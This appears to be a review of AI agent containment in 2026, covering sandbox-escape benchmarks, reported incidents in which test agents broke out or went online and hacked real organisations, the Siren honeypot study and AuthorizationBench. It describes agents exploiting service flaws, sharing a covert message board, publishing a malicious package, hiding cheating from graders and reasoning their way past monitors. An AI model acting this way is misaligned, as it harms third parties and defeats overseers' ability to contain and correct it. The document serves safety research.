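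Every task included a deliberate weakness, so the results show that a capable agent is likely to find a known mistake if one exists, not that models can escape from a container that is up to date and correctly configured. The researchers made mistakes too while developing the benchmark. Models found four unplanned ways to the secret text, two of which relied on default login details they had left in the virtual machine. If specialists in sandbox security can overlook such things, an ordinary developer setting up an agent probably will too. Marchand and colleagues recommend that developers treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient by default.

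### The December 2026 network test

SandboxEscapeBench covers only known weaknesses. AISI's more recent work tests whether models can get through defences that contain no planted route. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a poorly protected small company, did include a route planted for an attacker to find. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. AISI reported that the model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps.

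On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which gives results for Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security controls and no planted route. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the network with the security company SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

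| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. No human helped the models. AISI observed them forming and testing hypotheses and building their own tools, which it hadn't seen models do in its earlier simulated networks.

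Several conditions made the test easier. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit the models' help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automated defences but no security staff watching and responding. It was also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. A setup mistake initially gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, but no login credentials. The models had no internet access. AISI describes the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

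The setup mistake matters less for judging sandboxes than for judging outside attackers. AISI compares the models to an intruder who already has a foothold in the network. An agent that a company runs on its own systems also starts with a foothold, because it needs one to do its work.

Zero Energy is a company network, so solving it doesn't show that a model can break a hypervisor or gVisor. But those components protect an operator only if agents don't find unknown flaws in them, and models are getting better at finding such flaws too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests in which models looked for previously unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any in the most difficult group. AISI's results also support OpenAI's decision to rate both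 Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that rating by carrying out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a general goal.

A typical solution took many hours, which would give defenders time to notice an attack if they were watching. Strong isolation can make watching harder. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software couldn't see inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic replied that the barrier containing the agent also keeps that software out. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve activity logs afterwards, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

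## The 2026 incidents in which agents left their test environments

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed that agents in their tests had acted on the real internet in ways the testers hadn't intended. Most of these agents were taking cybersecurity tests, which developers run without some of the safeguards that normally stop models from helping with hacking, so containing the agents depended mostly on the test environment. At OpenAI, the agents broke out of an environment built to keep them offline. In the other cases, someone had left the internet connection open, by mistake or on purpose.

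### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in containers with no direct internet access. They installed software through an internal OpenAI service that fetched packages from outside. Like an egress proxy, the service was a narrow opening that OpenAI controlled. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that previously unknown flaws in this service became the agents' main route to the internet.

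The first signs appeared in May, in unrelated training runs. On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't open. It tried to get online through the package service and failed. Four days later, an agent that was missing a file left a note in the service asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, so they could do this without exploiting a flaw.

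By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop, and the agents kept using the service so heavily that it went down on 4 July.

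OpenAI discovered the takeover only then. It rebuilt the service, withdrew the shared login, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, an agent reached the internet again. The agents could still reach the same service, and they had found another flaw in it.

On 9 July, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine hosting their containers. One then tried to connect directly to the internet, and OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. The controls still worked after the agent had taken over the virtual machine, so they evidently didn't depend on it. But they had to allow connections to the package service, and the agent got out through that service.

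The agents inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, might hold answers to their tests. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems, using flaws in the platform and login details that its users had exposed online. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to agents that were attacking its internal research systems, and on 20 July OpenAI connected those agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face. By then agents had been back online for 12 days. Some of the agents attacking OpenAI's systems had left a container through a publicly known kernel flaw that OpenAI hadn't yet patched.

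Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the missed signs, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. When OpenAI repaired the service in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, also reviewed the models' behaviour. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that independent findings came out on the same day as OpenAI's.

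OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to pass the test by finding its answers. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. During training, OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded the research model for taking similar shortcuts.

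These agents were overeager rather than hostile, but they searched for flaws for days, shared what they found, and sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders. A sandbox needs to be about as strong to contain them as to contain hostile agents.

OpenAI removed the package service from these research environments and now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control. In June, staff received an alert but let the test continue. Under a new rule, they are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says that its expanded monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion, but the earlier warning would have helped only if staff had acted on it.

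A better prompt might also have helped. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the harness and system prompt that it uses in Codex. Their tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to as little as 1% of what it was with the simpler prompts that OpenAI uses for research models. The experiments changed the harness and the prompt together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from the prompt.

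### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. Irregular, an outside company, built the test environments.

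The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. They didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack. The environment should have been offline, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left it connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the secret on its fictional target, then came across a real company with a nearly identical name. It attacked that company in four runs. It gained access to several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account.

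Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, to get its fictional target to install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them exposed a security company's login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour.

The test environment shut down an internal research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model scanned about 9,000 addresses looking for the target elsewhere and broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company. It stopped when it identified the company as real.

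In August, Anthropic realised that its search had missed some runs with internet access. Among them it found a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, which made the task impossible. It tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run, and between attempts it broke into a third party's system and read one person's private information.

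Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to security. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and a Claude model reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The earliest of the three incidents reported in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the January incident for about seven. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the first three affected organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

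Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It has since added a classifier that blocks an action and ends the task if a model aggressively probes its environment or unexpectedly gets online. It also asks outside testers to confirm before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to check that the task can be solved. If anyone had checked that the environment was sealed, they would probably have found the open connection before any agent used it.

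### Meta, AISI and the October cut-off

Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model then exploited a flaw in a third party's service. According to The News' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration*, Irregular said that this was the same problem Anthropic had disclosed and that it involved no "sandbox escape". Irregular has an interest in making its mistake sound simple, but Anthropic's account of the shared problem supports Irregular's description. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, reports that Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts.

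AISI had given its agents internet access because they needed to download tools and because it wanted to measure what they could do under the conditions a human attacker would have. Virtual machines separated the agents from the rest of AISI's systems, and no agent tried to break out. But AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people and systems alone, because it hadn't thought that models with safety training needed to be told.

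AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on a person being alert.

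These actions began on 25 July. AISI noticed them on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and it stopped all the runs within about an hour. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, but is now adding it, along with finer control over which servers an agent can contact. Testers must also justify internet access each time. AISI will check that tasks are solvable, because a faulty prompt had led agents in some runs to believe they could succeed only by going beyond the task. The prompt was not the only cause, since agents in other runs went too far even with the instructions they needed.

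Anthropic reported further problems on 9 October, this time from internal use as well as tests. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes how Claude submitted real forms and worked around restrictions on websites. Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, so a model in those tests can no longer submit a form on a real website, regardless of how it interprets the site's rules. The change probably makes tests of how models use the web less realistic.

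### Which boundaries the agents broke

News reports often describe all of these agents as having escaped. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks*, for example, has Claude reaching the internet after "escaping testing sandboxes". Anthropic's own account contradicts this, because the connection was already open. The organisations' descriptions of the four sets of security tests give a clearer picture:

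| Organisation | Planned internet access | How the agents got online | Did they break a working network boundary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Only through controlled internal services | Unknown flaws in the package service | Yes |
| Anthropic | None | A misconfiguration had left the connection open | No |
| Meta | None | The same misconfiguration, according to Irregular | No |
| AISI | Open | As planned | No |

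Because of this difference, OpenAI needed a sandbox that could withstand agents capable of finding new flaws, while Anthropic and Meta needed someone to check that the planned limit existed. The agents in the Anthropic and Meta incidents still broke into other people's systems, but they didn't have to defeat a network control to reach them.

The open connection wasn't always obvious. Mythos 5 got online with login details it found during its task, and the research model got online through the machines it was attacking. Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape in the three incidents it reported in July, but the agents did explore until they found the opening. An agent whose job is to search for gaps can therefore find one that a tester would never come across.

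### What the models believed

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It said the models had arguably been reasonable to think the systems they found were simulated. In its September alignment assessment, Anthropic withdrew much of that defence, writing that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness.

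The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Early in its run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be a real attack and unacceptable. It then persuaded itself that the internet it could see was simulated. When Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, they judged 79% to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified only about 1% that way in its written reasoning.

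Anthropic also reran Mythos 5 from the point just before it committed to publishing the package, changing what it had just seen. When the evidence looked more real, the share of reruns in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with publishing about as often, in roughly 45% of reruns. A line stating outright that the server was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by that route, although in 22% of these reruns it looked for a simulated alternative.

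The internal research model made more effort to check whether the internet was real. It ran tests and wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed copy. Here too the model seems to have favoured the answer that let it continue, since a separate copy of the model judged 66% of the same evidence to be signs of the real internet, against 31% during the run. In July Anthropic had cited this model's decision to stop as an encouraging sign. But when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

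Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had found a real website. When Anthropic paused the record of its run at various points and questioned it, 89% of the time it answered that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to access the company's system. It apparently assumed that the company had agreed to take part. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that it had no permission. The early version of Opus 4.6 also treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, but never called them simulated.

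This evidence doesn't establish what the models believed. Their answers changed with the wording of the question. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described its answer as a private note, compared with 13% when it didn't. Output from a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text sometimes suggested that Mythos 5 registered the systems as real even while it called them simulated. The tool's output can include made-up explanations, so Anthropic treats this result as weak evidence.

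Biased reasoning can also mislead a second model that reads it. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the agent's reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. This supports the decision to hide an agent's explanations from Claude Code's auto mode classifier. That classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's, possibly because the research model's actions looked like a normal security exercise, which the classifier's instructions exempt from blocking.

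### Claims and instructions in the prompt

The prompts in Anthropic's tests falsely told the models that they had no internet access. This statement couldn't block a connection, and it gave a model that found one a reason to think the connection was simulated. But it can't fully explain the incidents, because Opus 4.7 was told the same thing and still recognised that a website was real.

Anthropic now advises testers to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected, and the model can follow it without working out whether what it sees is real.

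Instructions did help when Anthropic added them to the records of the incidents and reran the models from there. A note that access was prohibited stopped Opus 4.7 from touching the real company's system in every rerun. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it had read was a reminder to stay within the named systems, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of its own work. The model was already deep in an attack when it received the reminder, so the same instruction might have worked better at the start of a run.

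Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. The surroundings were in fact simulated, so it is hard to judge from these runs what the same model would do on the real internet.

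Giving the agent a way to stop may work better than a reminder. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, the model ended the task every time within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had been looking for such an option. But the option only helps if the developer anticipates that a task may become impossible and the agent chooses to stop, so it doesn't replace closing the connection.

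### Why the counts are not failure rates

The rate of three incidents in 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, is less reassuring than it sounds. The three incidents involved six runs, and the search had missed the fourth incident. The total also includes many runs in which the agent may never have found an open connection or had reason to look for one. Dividing four incidents by 481 million transcripts would be even less meaningful, because that search deliberately included much work unrelated to security.

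The rate in AISI's figures is much higher, 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, but these runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained effort. At OpenAI, agents shared what they learned through the message board, so one agent's discovery could lead many others to break the same rule.

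The testing conditions also differed from ordinary use. The agents were told to attack something, they often had no legitimate way to succeed, and their usual safeguards were off. Few of these conditions apply when a user asks an agent to fix a bug. But the counts include only the incidents that somebody found, and people working outside test environments may keep poorer records than the companies that searched their own.

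The 82% from Anthropic's simulated exercises isn't a failure rate either. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the figure. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often the conditions behind such behaviour, such as an impossible task or unclear permission, arise when people use its models.

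## What agents do when a boundary is weak

The incidents of 2026 don't show how often an agent will use an opening it finds, because the agents met different openings and had different reasons to use them. Two studies from the autumn of 2026 gave many agents the same weak boundaries and counted what they did. In Anthropic's Siren, the agent works in a sandbox with a gap in it. In a benchmark from three American universities, nothing blocks the agent from taking actions its user hasn't authorised.

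### How Siren works

Siren tests whether an agent will leave its sandbox to finish a routine job in software development or operations. Anthropic published it on 24 November 2026 and now runs it on new Claude models before release. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) wanted to learn what models do when they escape a sandbox, and why. They therefore gave the agent no instruction to escape, whereas SandboxEscapeBench measured whether agents could escape when told to.

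Each job runs in one of 26 sandboxes that Anthropic weakened on purpose. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a report for the Chinese technology site DoNews (杨, 2026), says they include Docker containers, gVisor containers, virtual machines and sandboxes built with Linux namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process a restricted view of the system. A honeypot sits outside the boundary as bait. It is a credential, a file or a simulated internet service that would make the job easier. The task description may add pressure, such as a deadline, a warning about the consequences of failure or a demand for a thorough search. It never includes an instruction to leave the sandbox or permission to use anything outside it.

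The weak sandbox sits inside a second, hardened one with no connection to the outside world, so an agent that escapes reaches only the bait and can't attack a real company by mistake.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox*, reports that the test has more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model takes the same test. Anthropic tested six models without the safeguards it adds to its released products: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5.

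### Reaching outside and misusing what is there

Siren has three measures, each narrower than the one before. Reaching outside means the agent accesses, or tries to access, something beyond the sandbox. Use means it then applies what it found to the task. Misaligned use means no reasonable reading of the task allowed that use. If an agent has to restart a service but lacks the password, opening a folder outside the sandbox would count as reaching outside, and logging in with a password found there would count as use. The use would be misaligned if nothing in the task could reasonably be read as permission.

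The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series) reached outside in 21 to 32% of scenarios, but their rate of misaligned use was only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. In a set of 1,700 scenarios, the lowest of these rates is about 10 cases and the highest is almost 440. The ranges for the newest models also imply that when one of them reached outside, it went on to misaligned use at most about 8% of the time.

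News reports gave very different impressions because they used different measures. The headline of Cross (2026), *AI Agent Escapes Hit 32% Without Guardrails*, gives the highest rate of reaching outside. Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026) quotes a WIRED article in which the newer models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6 to 1.6% of the time, which is the rate of misaligned use. Both figures are correct, but the higher one matters more to someone who relies on a sandbox to keep a password away from an agent, because the protection has failed once the agent reads the password, whatever it does next.

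Faisal describes a similar result from a separate set of more than 1,800 escape scenarios, in which Mythos 5 used outside material 39% of the time. The rate was lower for three of the newer models, at 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic isn't sure why the newer models do better. In the WIRED article, O'Rahilly said that Anthropic had added training on respecting boundaries, both in the examples that models learn to imitate and in some of the environments where they learn by trial and error. He said this "could be a driving factor". He also suggested that smarter models might resist temptation better because they reason about whether to give in. The results fit the training explanation better. Haiku 5.5 is the smallest model of its series but is among the models with little misaligned use, while the much larger Mythos 5 has the highest rate of it among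 the six.

None of these figures, including the 32%, estimates how often agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary work. Every Siren scenario gives the agent both a gap in the sandbox and a reason to use it, and an ordinary session may have neither. *When an agent can escape* (claudenews, 2026) objects that the temptation is still familiar, since working agents also run into missing credentials and dead ends, and that is a fair reason to take the behaviour seriously.

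The fixed scenarios allow a fairer comparison between models than scenarios that researchers adapt to each model. A model could still have a weakness that none of the 1,700 scenarios tests.

### Which wording made a difference

Removing the deadlines and cost warnings that put pressure on the agent changed the rate of reaching outside by at most 6 percentage points. Two other kinds of wording, which appeared in some scenarios, had a much larger effect. One put the model in charge of the whole machine, and the other asked for an exhaustive search with a list of everything the model had looked at. According to Faisal, removing such text cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models.

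When models reached outside the sandbox, they were therefore probably often trying to follow their instructions. A model given authority over "the machine" may well assume that this includes a folder outside the sandbox, and a model that must list everything it checked has a reason to check more. This also helps to explain why the newer models reached outside so often but misused so little of what they reached.

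A developer could easily write either phrase in an ordinary prompt without thinking about the sandbox. Someone who wants an agent to search thoroughly should therefore state the limits of the search.

### What the mitigations changed

O’Rahilly and Kaviani tested three additions that a developer could make without retraining the model. They described the sandbox and its rules in the system prompt, gave the model a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox, and had auto mode check the model's actions before they ran. The results for the prompt and the reporting tool come from Faisal, those for auto mode from Cross, and the combined rates of misaligned use from 杨.

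| Addition | Result |
|---|---|
| A description of the sandbox, with six rules | Reaching outside fell by 68–96% |
| A tool for reporting weaknesses | Reaching outside fell by 7–33 points |
| Auto mode, in offline replays | Blocked the first forbidden read or download in 96–100% of cases of misaligned use |
| All three together | Models reached outside in 0–3.7% of scenarios; misaligned use was 0% in five models and 0.1% in Mythos 5 |

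The description named the type of sandbox and gave instructions, including one to stop and say so if the task needed something the model hadn't received. With this text in the prompt, the newer models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, down from at least 21%, a reduction of roughly 90% or more. The smallest reduction in the table, 68%, must therefore belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, the two models that most often misused what they found.

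That limits how far the result applies to prompts in general. The newer models had already learned in training to respect boundaries, and the only reason a Siren scenario gives an agent to leave is to finish its job. If such an agent doesn't know where the boundary is, or assumes it may cross it, a clear rule gives it the information it lacks. Siren doesn't include agents with aims of their own, which would already have decided to ignore the rule, so there is no reason to expect a 96% reduction from them.

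The reporting tool lets the agent report a weakness instead of exploiting it or giving up on the task. Permission to end a broken task had a similar effect in Anthropic's reruns of its test incidents. If someone reads the reports, the operator can also learn about weaknesses that they would not learn about from an agent that stayed within the boundary without reporting them.

The auto mode figures need more caution. Cross attributes them to Claude Code data without naming Siren, although O'Rahilly and Kaviani confirm that they used Siren to test auto mode. They also used it to tune auto mode, so if the figures come from Siren, the classifier may have done better on these scenarios than it would on unfamiliar ones. An offline replay also feeds the classifier the record of a finished run, so it shows whether the classifier would have blocked the command but not what the agent would have tried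 next. Even so, 96 to 100% is well above auto mode's result on overeager actions from real sessions, of which it missed 17% in March. This may be because taking a password from outside a sandbox is easier to recognise as a violation than misjudging what a user meant by "clean up".

The most impressive result came from combining the additions, which cut Mythos 5's misaligned use from a quarter of scenarios to about 2 in 1,700. According to Faisal, Anthropic concludes that clear rules "do more than any wall". Siren can't support a claim that strong, because Anthropic had put a flaw in every sandbox it tested. Without that flaw, a sandbox would have contained the agent whether or not the agent read the rules. In 杨's more cautious account, Anthropic's view is that the additions don't replace configuring a sandbox properly and fixing its flaws.

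### Whether the models recognised the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Siren is vulnerable to this because its scenarios follow a pattern in which an agent doing a routine job finds a convenient gap with just the right credential on the other side. According to claudenews, Anthropic acknowledges that its newer models may have been more cautious because they suspected a test.

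Those models do seem to notice tests more often. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses figures from the system card for Mythos 5.2. In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge scored whether awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices. The judge found that it had in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema criticises Anthropic for not saying in which direction the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much.

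These audits are only a rough check, because they weren't Siren runs. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness score, but their rates of misaligned use in Siren were at most 1.6% and 12.7% respectively, so this kind of awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

There is evidence that models behave better on honeypot tasks partly because they recognise them as tests. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the effect of adding a line at the start of a honeypot task to tell the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed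 as a honeypot. peralice spent only a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a model's score on honeypots could improve faster than its conduct elsewhere.

By contrast, O'Rahilly told WIRED that, in other experiments, Claude behaved more responsibly when it thought a scenario was real. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar situations from actual use. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in actual use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose.

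Hsu and Arnesen found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference to its results. Telling it what the test measured improved them substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. This may reconcile their findings with peralice's, because a line about "a benchmark that measures agent behaviour" reveals the test's purpose as well as its existence. In Siren, a model that thought the job was a test of resourcefulness might reach outside more often than it would in real work, while one that thought it was a test of obedience might do so less often. The published rates could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of behaviour in real work, and they don't show which guess was more common.

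### A benchmark for staying within authorization

An agent can exceed what its user authorised without leaving any sandbox. In October 2026, Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether agents stay within that authorisation when nothing prevents them from doing more (*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*). They call this property authorization alignment and their test AuthorizationBench.

Each task has an "authorization contract", written *A* = (*I*, *C*, *O*). *I* is the user's instruction, *C* is a set of criteria for completing the task, and *O* is a set of actions outside the user's authorization. A run completes the task if it meets at least one criterion in *C*, and it is out of authorization if it includes at least one action in *O*. The out-of-authorization rate is the share of all runs that include such an action. In one task, the user asks the agent to find the cause of a programming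 error and to consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix but also uses the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code, so the run both completes the task and is out of authorization.

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases in which an agent had gone too far. They turned these into 286 tasks in ten fields, including software, travel, finance and healthcare, mostly by changing the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure. The pressure might be a vague instruction, an old instruction still in the agent's memory, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. In 118 tasks, the pressure comes from text written by an attacker.

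The agent can always finish in a permitted way, and no access control blocks the forbidden way. Nothing it reads warns it against the forbidden action. It can question a simulated user, played by another model, who answers only when asked and refuses anything in *O*.

The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents acted outside their authorization in 19.2% of them. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 10.5%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, to 26.6%, for GLM 5.3. The harness affected the rate for some models. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was about 14% in two harnesses and 18.9% in the third.

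| Comparison | Out-of-authorization rate | Could the difference be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% | Yes |
| The forbidden action did direct harm, or did none | 17.9% or 20.8% | Yes |
| Pressure from an attacker's text, or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% | Unlikely |
| The agent asked the user before finishing, or didn't | 14.0% or 21.6% | Unlikely |

More reasoning didn't reduce overstepping overall, which counts against the idea that models overstep because they haven't thought enough. Runs that completed their task were out of authorization almost as often as runs in general, at 19.1% of 6,327. Some agents overstepped and still failed. When a user asked for a sales target stored in the workspace, Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the home folder outside the workspace, read a private finance file and ran out of steps.

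Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, such as an outdated note or an inconvenient procedure, than when an attacker's text urged them to. Developers have spent years training models to resist such attacks, but ordinary pressure contains nothing hostile for a model to recognise. However, the attacks were fixed texts, and an attacker who adapted them to each model might have succeeded more often.

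Agents that consulted the user overstepped less often, even after the researchers adjusted for the model, the harness, the reasoning effort and the field. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since agents may ask more often when the limit is easier to notice. Asking would probably help less with real users. The simulated user refused every forbidden action, whereas the people in Yan's experiment approved most of the overreaching actions that their own rules sent to them for approval.

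AuthorizationBench's 19.2% isn't comparable with Siren's 0.6 to 1.6%. Siren excludes anything that a reasonable reading of the task permits, while AuthorizationBench counts every action on its list, including some that follow from a vague instruction. AuthorizationBench also didn't include the newer Claude models. Its 19.2% could be too low, because agents can overstep in ways that aren't on the list and each run was limited to five minutes and 35 turns. Many agents now work unattended for far longer.

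Even with the list, people and models can disagree about where authorization ends. A person checked 100 of the automated judgments and agreed with 97. In one of the other three, a user had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venues, cities and ticket tiers. The person thought this went beyond the request, but the model judging the run treated the extra details as useful context.

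## Which control holds against which kind of agent

The three controls depend on the agent's cooperation to different degrees, so an agent's reason for crossing a limit matters much more for some than for others. In this table, a control "holds" if it stops the forbidden action whether or not the agent cooperates.

| Kind of agent | Instruction in the prompt | Permission rule | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
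| Mistaken | Helps, but the agent may not realise that the rule applies, because it has the facts wrong | Holds for calls that the rule matches. The agent isn't looking for another route, though it may take one by accident | Holds for everything outside the boundary. The agent can still ruin the files it has to edit |
| Overeager | Helps if the rule is clear and the agent has a permitted way to finish or stop | Holds for a tool denied outright, if no other tool does the same job. Often fails for shell commands, because the agent tries another route after a refusal | Holds if it has no gap. An agent stuck on its task may search until it finds one |
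| Hijacked | Unreliable. The attacker's text competes with the rule, and the attacker can try many times | Same limits as for an overeager agent. A careless approval can also let the attack through | Holds for the files and servers it closes off. Data can leave through a server it leaves open |
| Deliberately misbehaving | Doesn't hold. The agent can understand the rule and ignore it | Holds only if no other tool has the same effect and the agent can't change the settings | The best of the three, but the agent can keep looking for flaws for as long as it runs |

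The instruction column varies most because instructions depend on the model to enforce them, and the model is the part that has gone wrong. In Siren, where the agents had no aim beyond finishing a job, written rules prevented most attempts to reach outside. An agent with its own aim learns where the boundary is from the same rules.

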